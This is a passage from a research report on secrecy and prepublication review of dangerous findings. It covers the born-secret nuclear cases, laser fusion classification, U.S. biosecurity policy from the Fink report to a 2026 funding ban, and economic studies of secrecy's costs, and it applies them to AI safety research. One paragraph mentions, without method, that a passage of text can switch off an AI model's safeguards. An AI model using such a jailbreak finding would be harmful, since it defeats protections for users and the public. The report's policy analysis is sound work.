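In September 1979, newspapers published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* entry. Wellerstein thought the appeal judges had looked doubtful about calling something secret when its author had derived it from public information. The judges never ruled, so it remains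 unclear whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to people who have never had access to its secrets.

The case is weak evidence about whether publication does harm. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China already had hydrogen bombs in 1979, and any other country would first have needed a working fission bomb to trigger a hydrogen bomb.

### Clearances and laser fusion

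Nuclear secrecy also affected scientists' careers. In late 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Robert Vought should have a security clearance. His work on the Pennsylvania book as a graduate student counted against him, even though the authors had made the cuts the government requested. Stephens had to testify that the affair had been a fuss about nothing.

The most famous dispute concerned J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who later chaired a committee of scientific advisers that opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance after a hearing that examined both his past links with Communists and his advice on the bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022 because it considered the process unfair. Oppenheimer's case gave other advisers a reason to keep unpopular technical opinions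 to themselves, though how many did so is unknown.

Secrecy lasted longer in laser fusion, which uses lasers to compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The beams can strike the pellet directly or heat the inside of a small metal container, which then gives off X-rays that compress the pellet. The X-ray method resembles how a hydrogen bomb works, so the American government kept much of it secret even though one aim was to generate electricity. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission also applied its secrecy rules to KMS Fusion, a Michigan company that was paying for its own research.

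The government released some work on direct compression in 1972, but it kept most of the X-ray method secret until December 1993. By then, scientists in Japan and Germany had published their own research on the method, and American specialists could not openly discuss the same ideas with them. After the release, American researchers could publish the basic physics of the metal containers, along with many of their earlier fuel designs and experimental results. In 2022, researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used the X-ray method to get more energy from the fuel than their laser had delivered.

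The foreign papers suggest that American secrecy achieved little in its last years. It is much less clear how much secrecy delayed fusion energy, because the field also needed far more powerful lasers and better ways to compress the fuel evenly.

### Secret designs and scarce materials

Few countries have built nuclear weapons, but secrecy may not be the main reason. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. During the war, some Manhattan Project scientists, including Szilard and James Franck, warned officials that the basic ideas would not stay secret. According to the CERN Courier, they thought many countries and even private groups could make bombs if they could get the material.

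Later events mostly support them. The Pennsylvania group worked out implosion in a series of seminars, and the students of the 1970s produced designs from libraries, but none of them had plutonium. The students were arguing for better protection of nuclear material. Censorship therefore should not get credit for the difference between the number of people who could sketch a bomb and the number of countries that have one.

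The two kinds of control overlap, because some secrets concern how to make the material. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. The designs helped Pakistan more than a general account of how a bomb works would have, because making the material was the hardest step.

Using some dangerous AI findings, such as a passage of text that switches off a model's safeguards, requires no step comparable to obtaining plutonium. Limiting access to the model, or to the computing power needed to run it, might prevent some misuse, much as controlling plutonium helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Once people have downloaded the model, preventing misuse would depend almost entirely on keeping the finding secret.

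## Review of dual-use research in the life sciences

Until 2001, governments that feared biological weapons mostly tried to control who could hold dangerous pathogens, much as they controlled plutonium, and worried less about published research. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September, someone sent anthrax through the American post and killed five people. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes how officials and scientists then began to ask whether some biological findings were too dangerous to publish. Biologists have now been screening papers and projects for more than twenty years, and have screened far more of them than the NSA ever handled in cryptography.

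### Mousepox, polio and the 1918 flu

Early in 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made a deadlier form of mousepox. They had added a mouse gene to the virus to create a contraceptive for wild rodents. The altered virus killed many mice, including some that were vaccinated or naturally resistant. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that the same change might help smallpox resist the vaccine. The scientists later argued that earlier papers by others, and later papers of their own, also showed how to make viruses more lethal, though those papers had received hardly any attention.

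In 2002, a team led by Eckard Wimmer at Stony Brook announced that it had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using short pieces of DNA ordered from a supplier. Restricting access to virus samples offers less protection if a skilled laboratory can make a virus from its sequence. This was one of the findings that came to worry security officials, although a security agency, DARPA, had funded the work.

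In 2005, scientists finished sequencing the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and a group at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the sequence to recreate it. The journals published the papers after deciding that the benefits outweighed the risks. As Rappert pointed out, these papers came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies. Officials could have asked years earlier whether they wanted anyone to recreate the virus.

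### The Fink report and self-governance

The National Academies had meanwhile asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, how to keep biology from helping terrorists. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in late 2003, with a publication date of 2004. It listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before work began, namely those that would:

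- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resist useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The Fink committee wanted scientists to do most of this reviewing themselves. Biologists had set a precedent in 1974, when they paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then agreed on safety guidelines. The committee proposed to extend the local review that grew out of that episode. It left publication decisions to the journals. In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them in the United States, had already agreed to change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its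 benefits. According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, the same editors held that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. An editor could not easily follow both principles when a paper's methods were the dangerous part.

On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The board could only advise. In 2007, it separated ordinary dual-use research, which covers nearly all of biology, from dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. The board expected few projects to qualify as DURC. Its guidance set out who should review a project and what they should ask, but Rappert found that neither this nor later guidance explained how to weigh a possible attack against a possible treatment.

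### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two groups, both with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wanted to know whether that could change. They studied this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam genetically altered H5N1, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with the rest of the virus from the 2009 flu pandemic, and this hybrid also spread through the air. The researchers hoped that health officials could watch for similar mutations in wild viruses. In summer 2011, Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka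 his to *Nature*.

In December 2011, the NSABB advised both journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Under Directive 189, officials could not order such cuts unless they invoked export controls. They could have tried to classify the papers, but *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* called that impractical because the scientists had done all the research in an unclassified setting. Some of the findings were also already public, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

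Redaction also required a way to give the missing details to public-health scientists who needed them, and officials had none ready. In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers paused this kind of work. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard more about the experiments and concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full.

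The NSABB met again at the end of March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board said that new information had made immediate misuse look less likely and the benefits to public health look greater. For example, Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. One member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been less interested in a rigorous analysis than in "how to get us out of this difficult situation".

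*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted that both papers had been modified, but the changes mainly added explanation and did not remove the mutations. The request for redaction therefore delayed the papers by several months without keeping anything secret.

A majority vote is supposed to protect against one member's bad judgement, but most of this board changed its mind within about three months. Either the first decision rested on poor information or the second gave way to pressure, and it is impossible to tell which from the outcome alone. Security officials were not obviously better placed to judge. Rappert cited a study by Kathleen Vogel that found American intelligence analysts lacked the means to assess the practical know-how behind the H5N1 experiments. They could read that a virus had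 spread between ferrets, but could not easily tell how hard it would be for someone else to repeat the work.

Fouchier had a separate dispute with the Dutch government over export controls. European Union rules require a permit to export certain sensitive technology, including know-how about some pathogens, but they exempt basic scientific research. The government decided that the exemption did not cover Fouchier's methods, and that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as an export. He applied for a permit under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a permit. Joseph Meyer had made much the same argument as the Dutch government in 1977, about cryptography papers, but no court tested it at the time.

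### Lists, pauses and panels

In the same week as the board's reversal, the American government issued its first policy on DURC. It named 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, anthrax and Ebola, and seven kinds of experiment much like those in the Fink report. Agencies had to search their grants for projects that involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment. They then judged whether each project was DURC and, if so, agreed on precautions with the researcher. A companion policy in 2014 moved the first stages of this review to universities and required each one to set up a review committee.

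A list is quick to apply and gives researchers fair warning, but it covers only the dangers its drafters foresee. Neither mousepox nor poliovirus was among the 15 agents, so the policy would not have covered two of the three experiments that had started the discussion.

The next intervention followed a series of accidents in 2014, when American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, if they might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous to mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. Officials now feared both that someone might copy a method and that a virus might escape from the laboratory, and removing details from a paper does not prevent an escape.

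NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review before the final funding decision, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. When a funding agency identified a proposal as likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services, which weighed the risks and benefits and could recommend changes. By the start of 2023, only three projects had reached the panel.

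According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, the NSABB concluded in 2023 that the various policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. It wanted a wider scope, consistent definitions and faster, clearer guidance. Snyder and colleagues, cited in the same working paper, complained that the board was supposed to give researchers technical help with difficult cases, but that agencies rarely consulted it and it stopped offering that help after the H5N1 dispute. They proposed an independent authority that would let people report incidents without punishment and reserve penalties for more serious failures.

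In May 2024, the government merged the DURC rules and the 2017 framework into one policy with a longer list of agents. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months. In June 2025, NIH ended its support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended its support for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

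### The 2026 funding ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) drops the list of pathogens. It bars federal money for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes cover six of the Fink report's seven categories and add two others, making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct pathogen. They also include creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The Fink committee had wanted experts to discuss most of these experiments before they went ahead, whereas the new policy denies them federal funding.

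A proposal goes through these stages:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five people analyse the risks and benefits before they apply.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
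4. A single outside review body advises the agency, normally within 90 days. Intelligence and defence agencies may give it information.
5. If the project crosses the line later, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Officials can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, of work critical to national security. Researchers and institutions that break the rules, even by failing to recognise and report an unexpected result, can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

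The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for sensitive manuscripts but leaves the decision to them. However, its definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, so an agency could refuse to fund an experiment because of what people could learn from the paper. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents by software, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

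Scientists disagreed about the policy, and some who had wanted stricter control were uneasy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, reported that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and long-standing critic of risky pathogen research, thought the wording so uncertain that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's view that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

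There was some evidence of false alarms. NIH had suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use the pathogens directly. The suspensions were to last until NIH wrote its own rules. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. In November 2026, after the 120-day deadline had passed, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the guidance as pending and the research as paused. Some of the work had been idle for well over a year by then.

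### How little the screeners flagged

Journals and funders have flagged very few papers or projects. Rappert collected most of the available counts:

| Who screened | What they screened | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | About 1 in 5,300 |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | About 1 in 2,600 |
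| NIH, grants to outside laboratories, early 2012 | 381 projects on high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | About 1 in 38 |
| NIH, its own laboratories, early 2012 | 404 projects on high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 0 | None |

The Nature group rejected none of its 28 flagged papers on security grounds. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down because the science was weak. Of the 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 27 countries who answered an online survey, 11 had experience of biosecurity review and none had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds.

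The NSA, by comparison, raised concerns about roughly one in every 15 to 25 cryptography papers, more than 100 times the Nature group's rate. Much of that gap arises because the NSA saw papers from one sensitive specialty, while the journals screened everything from plant genetics to cell biology. When NIH looked only at outside projects on dangerous pathogens, its rate was fairly close to the NSA's.

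A low rate of flagged papers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them, and the counts fit both explanations. If one biology paper in 1,000 is dangerous, the Nature group received about 74 dangerous papers, and its editors missed at least 46 of them even if all 28 flags were correct. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the group received about seven, and at least 21 of the flags were false alarms.

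There are good reasons to think that danger really is rare. Most biology has nothing to do with pathogens. A new paper usually adds little to what earlier ones revealed, and the most alarming experiments tend to need expensive equipment and years of practice. Rappert also noted that biological attacks have been few, although that leaves reviewers little experience to learn from.

But reviewers often made little effort to identify dual-use research. David Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences sent a survey to 400 life-science journals, and 155 answered. Only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, as *One Study, Two Paths* reported, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another seemed to think it meant using two methods of peer review. Most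 of these review systems also depended on scientists to flag their own work, and several studies have found that few working scientists think about misuse.

After 2001, the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, much of it on the kind of work that might cause concern, yet the same handful of experiments kept coming up in every discussion. The Australians' complaint about mousepox fits this pattern, since similar findings attracted little notice when nobody had primed readers to worry. Some cases were probably missed, but nobody can say how many, or whether any of them mattered.

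Scientists may also remove some dangers before a reviewer sees them. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents had changed their work because they worried about bioterrorism. Some had dropped projects, ended collaborations or withheld results, mostly before publication, according to Lab Manager. These decisions may have prevented harm or prevented useful research, and a journal's count would not include them. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to answer.

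Independent experts could test self-reporting directly by re-reading a random sample of the work that nobody flagged. The 2026 policy allows something similar, since the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals in which researchers reported no danger. If it publishes the results, outsiders could estimate how much self-reporting misses. Counts of flagged work will be harder to compare with older ones, because researchers risked little by staying silent under the earlier rules but could now lose five years of funding for overlooking a danger. Flags will probably rise even if the research is no more dangerous.

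### Review before and after the experiment

A reviewer who sees a proposal can still change the experiment. Researchers who have not yet spent years on the work might use a weakened strain, answer the question without a live virus, or drop the riskiest step. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the virus exists, the researchers' careers depend on the result, and colleagues may have heard about it at conferences. Yet *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* found that many concerns become apparent only at publication. It also found that reviewers ultimately favoured publishing in all the best-known disputes, including those over the 1918 virus, the bird flus H5N1 and H7N1, and the synthesis of horsepox.

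Early review can miss dangerous results because a proposal does not contain them. A panel reading the mousepox proposal would have seen a plan for rodent control, just as the NSA saw nothing alarming in the grant proposal that led to RSA. Gronvall raised this objection to the 2026 policy, noting that scientists run experiments because they cannot predict what will happen. Under the scheme in RAND's working paper, researchers therefore assess a project before it starts, again by its midpoint and once more at the end. These assessments catch surprises sooner than a journal would, but they add paperwork for the majority of projects, which are harmless.

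Authors can also withhold only the dangerous part of a result. In 2013, researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin with no effective treatment. After consulting several federal agencies, they published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. CDC scientists later tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The reason for secrecy had been mistaken, but few people outside the original laboratory could have discovered this while the sequence was secret.

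## Measured effects of secrecy and security rules on research

A single case like the botulinum toxin cannot show how much secrecy usually harms research, so economists have studied episodes when a government restricted many researchers at once. They compared those researchers with similar ones who were less affected.

### Wartime patent secrecy

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. During the Second World War, it issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering about one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them in November 1945, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to estimate the effects of the secrecy orders.

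Staff from up to four agencies reviewed patent applications that examiners thought relevant to defence. A single agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, but all the agencies had to agree to lift one early. These rules resemble the vetoes in Bostrom and colleagues' model, which let the most cautious official decide. One official admitted in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

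Gross used government archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret for much longer. He also had records of about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. If sensitive subjects had done badly after the war regardless of secrecy, these patents should have done badly too.

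Gross tested whether firms left the affected fields. For each firm and field, he calculated the share of wartime applications that the office had made secret, then compared the firm's chance of filing any patent in that field before and after the war. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, for a firm with all its applications under secrecy orders compared with a firm with almost none.

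| Firms already patenting in the field before the war | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without wartime government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| With wartime government research contracts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Most of the damage came from heavy use of secrecy orders. Firms with more than three-quarters of their applications under secrecy orders were 24 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in the field than firms with a quarter or less. Firms in between were 9 or 10 points less likely, a difference that was hard to distinguish from chance. Secrecy orders are now far rarer than in wartime. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one per 5,000 applications.

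A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thought this unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, and the opposite happened. The figures for small firms are uncertain, though, because those that later received many orders may have been leaving their fields before the war. Their estimate for 1935–39 was already 27 points down, although it was too imprecise to rule out chance. Demand for military technology also fell in 1945, which could have driven some firms out even without secrecy.

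### Later inventions and sales

Patents filed early in the war stayed secret longest. A secrecy order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940, but almost nothing for one filed in 1945. Gross could therefore compare long and short periods of secrecy, using other patents from the same field and year to control for general trends.

Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely than those filed in 1940 to receive at least one later citation. Gross writes that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations, though his table gives 1.77. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Firms also cited their own secret patents about as often as before, which suggests that secrecy reduced citations by outsiders, who could not read the patents.

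The lost citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. The gap faded over longer periods, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions without making inventors permanently forget the original ideas. Gross found no clear effect on a patent's chance of receiving four or more citations.

Gross also found no effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Contractors held roughly 60% to 80% of the secret patents, so the measured harm to later invention applies to a minority of those patents. When he analysed all the patents together, he found no clear effect.

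The citation records start only in 1947, so Gross also counted how often later patent titles used words that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. Words from patents kept secret for long periods spread less, but he had fewer than 100 words from secret patents.

For commercial use, he searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patent titles:

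| Catalogue | Terms from open patents (of 527) | Terms from secret patents (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 40 | 2 |
| 1944 | 50 | 0 |
| 1946 | 59 | 1 |
| 1949 | 61 | 3 |
| 1955–56 | 81 | 6 |

If secrecy had made no difference, about four of the secret terms would probably have appeared in the 1944 catalogue. This is slim evidence from one company, and the gap between the expected and actual counts narrowed in one version of the search that allowed for misprints. Other companies may have sold products that did the same job.

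### Whether the secrecy worked

Gross traced new technical words such as "radar" and "fission" through other patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from the titles of secret patents spread no faster than other new words. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, there was no such jump for words from patents that officials had considered keeping secret but left open.

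Gross concluded that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. Wartime military classification probably contributed too. The words used in public also don't reveal what foreign governments learned privately from spies such as Klaus Fuchs.

The effect on American invention as a whole is uncertain. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948 that may reflect the end of military research projects. The orders may therefore have had little effect on total invention, but Gross had no comparable group of unaffected fields to check this against.

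### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

After the attacks of 2001, two American laws tightened control of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred some people from having them, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and citizens of countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism, unless those citizens were permanent US residents. A 2002 law made laboratories register their stocks and submit staff for security checks. Neither law required scientists to submit papers for review.

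Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. Their comparison group was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported the number of papers per million dollars of American funding:

| Pathogen | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
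| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues estimated that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the laws did not cause all of the increase. After adjusting for this, the cost rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

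Even these smaller figures may overstate how much the rules hindered research. Dias and colleagues could not match particular grants to particular papers. Funding also grew rapidly after 2001, and the extra money may have paid for buildings and equipment, or for projects that took years to publish. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, added that the study had not allowed for changes in the type of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. *Klebsiella* is a poor guide to these costs because it does not need such laboratories. These objections are sound, although Morse had some interest in defending the rules because he worked at the CDC and had helped to lead the committee behind the original 1990s version.

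After the rules took effect, scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year, more institutions took part, and new authors entered the field. However, authors also left research on both pathogens at a higher rate than before, while the departure rate for *Klebsiella* research did not rise. Morse suggested that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

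International collaboration grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. The laws should have affected this anthrax work least. Scientists may have avoided foreign partners out of caution, but something else could have caused the decline. In interviews, most researchers told Dias and colleagues that collaboration had increased overall, though the restrictions on sharing samples and entering laboratories made it slower.

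The benefits of the rules are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many thefts would have happened under the old rules. Morse reported that laboratories recorded no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010. They reported 88 possible losses, but investigators confirmed only one, which happened during one of 3,412 shipments. Someone with microbiological training can also collect many of the listed organisms from nature. And according to American investigators, the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters came from a federal laboratory, so keeping outsiders away from pathogens would not have been enough to prevent that attack.

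### Scientists cut off by the First World War

War can also cut scientists off from their colleagues' work, even without prepublication review. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and the German-led Central Powers received each other's journals late and stopped meeting at conferences. Allied scientists prolonged the separation until 1926 by boycotting their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects using papers from 160 leading journals, Nobel Prize nominations and lists of the world's university scientists.

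The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, compared with citations to research from home. Scientists probably did not know about the newer work, because they continued to cite the enemy's pre-war papers about as readily as before. If they had been refusing to credit the enemy out of patriotism, they would probably have cited those papers less too.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on leading research from home. For example, American biochemists had depended more on foreign work than American biologists had. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the enemy's research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

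Iaria and colleagues tested whether several other wartime disruptions could explain their result. It held when they excluded chemists, many of whom had joined weapons projects, and when they counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own side. Scientists who had relied on foreign research were no more likely than others to die during the war. These checks make the result fairly convincing. But the war cut off letters, visits and conferences as well as papers, so secrecy about publications alone would probably do less harm.

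Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output when their access was cut as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. Officials reviewing papers are also more likely to stop an important result than a routine one. Withholding a harmless paper may therefore do more harm than losing an average paper, which is how the earlier formula counted every false alarm.

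### Investigations of ties to China

In 2018, NIH began investigating whether scientists it funded had hidden links with foreign institutions, particularly in China. Jia, Roberts, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, examined the publications of more than 100,000 American scientists between 2010 and 2021. They compared those who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries.

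After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the comparison group, and the gap was larger when the study gave more weight to highly cited papers. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and worked more with China.

NIH never investigated most of these scientists, so much of the decline may be a chilling effect. It may also reflect worsening relations between the United States and China, which had many causes, and the pandemic's disruption of travel in the last two years of the study. Comparing these scientists with those who had collaborators in other countries accounts for the general loss of travel but not for China's unusually strict border controls.

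### Defence money without secrecy

Defence funding can change research even if the funder never asks to see a paper. It might crowd out private research by hiring scientists companies would otherwise employ, or crowd in private research by paying for laboratories, training and early discoveries that companies then build on.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied the effects of government research funding using data on industries in wealthy countries and on individual French firms. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more useful than it is. They therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars and international tensions and have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects.

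The study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to an increase of roughly 5% in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in. Companies employed more research staff, so the extra spending did not go only to higher wages. This is good evidence that defence money need not displace private research, but the study measured spending, not how much of the research outsiders could read. Displacement is more likely in a small field with few trained people, at least until more people can learn the work.

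How an agency chooses projects also matters. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong (2021) compared firms that narrowly won awards from a US Air Force programme for small businesses with firms that narrowly lost. The Air Force asked for particular technologies in the programme's conventional competitions, while in the newer open ones it let firms propose anything that might be useful.

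In open competitions, firms chose the subject of their research. Winning one made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, win other military contracts and obtain patents. Conventional awards had no measurable effect on these outcomes, though they helped firms win more awards from the same programme. The open competitions attracted younger firms with less military experience, so differences between the applicants may explain some of the gap. The study does not measure the effects of agency restrictions on publication.

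### Applying these results to AI

The harm depended partly on what else changed for researchers. Wartime patent orders prevented firms from selling or protecting their inventions, and many of the worst-affected firms left the field. The pathogen laws came with much new funding, so researchers kept entering the field even though each paper became more expensive. A security agency that both funds and restricts AI safety research might likewise attract more researchers but get less research per dollar, which a count of researchers would not show.

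None of these studies measured how many disasters the rules prevented. Gross showed that secret technical words stayed out of print, but could not show that an enemy would have used the inventions. Morse could count the thefts that happened, but not those the rules prevented. For the earlier formula, the studies give some idea of how much useful work restrictions deter or delay, but almost no idea of how much harm a dangerous finding would do.

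The amount of harm may also differ in AI. A patent order stopped firms from making money from an invention, often for years. A review lasting a few weeks would mainly delay an AI safety researcher's work, and perhaps lose them credit for being first. But AI develops quickly, and a delay of two and a half years could make a safety paper useless. The patent results suggest that large AI companies would suffer less than small groups, because the companies could keep building on their own unpublished findings.

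Much of the burden of the pathogen rules came from physical security. In a 2004–05 survey that Morse cited, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Reviewing an AI paper requires no locked freezers or sample inventories, but researchers might face similar costs if a government restricted access to the models themselves, since they would need secure computers and approved staff.

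American review of American AI papers would also differ from the isolation of 1914 because American researchers could still read foreign work. Foreign researchers and other Americans would lose access to whatever the reviewers withheld. Some of the harm would therefore fall on people outside the United States, and a study of American output alone would not measure it.

Patents, papers and citations are poor measures of safety research, because one finding that prevents a serious accident may be worth more than hundreds of ordinary papers. If an agency began reviewing papers on a published list of AI topics from a known date, researchers could test the effects of review more directly. They could compare those topics with related topics not on the list, measuring both how many papers appeared and how long developers took to fix reported flaws.

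## What researchers say about security money and restrictions

Publication counts can show that scientists left a field but rarely why. Surveys and interviews can reveal some of the reasons, although hardly anyone has asked AI researchers about security agencies in particular. The two most useful surveys date from 2019 and 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, and newer ones mostly cover other topics.

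*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies to a summer 2024 survey. Invitations went to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and the response rate was 7.6%. The survey covered opinions about AI's risks and benefits, not who pays for the research. When asked what one thing worried them most, about 11% mentioned malicious use, and one of those people named armed forces alongside criminals and companies.

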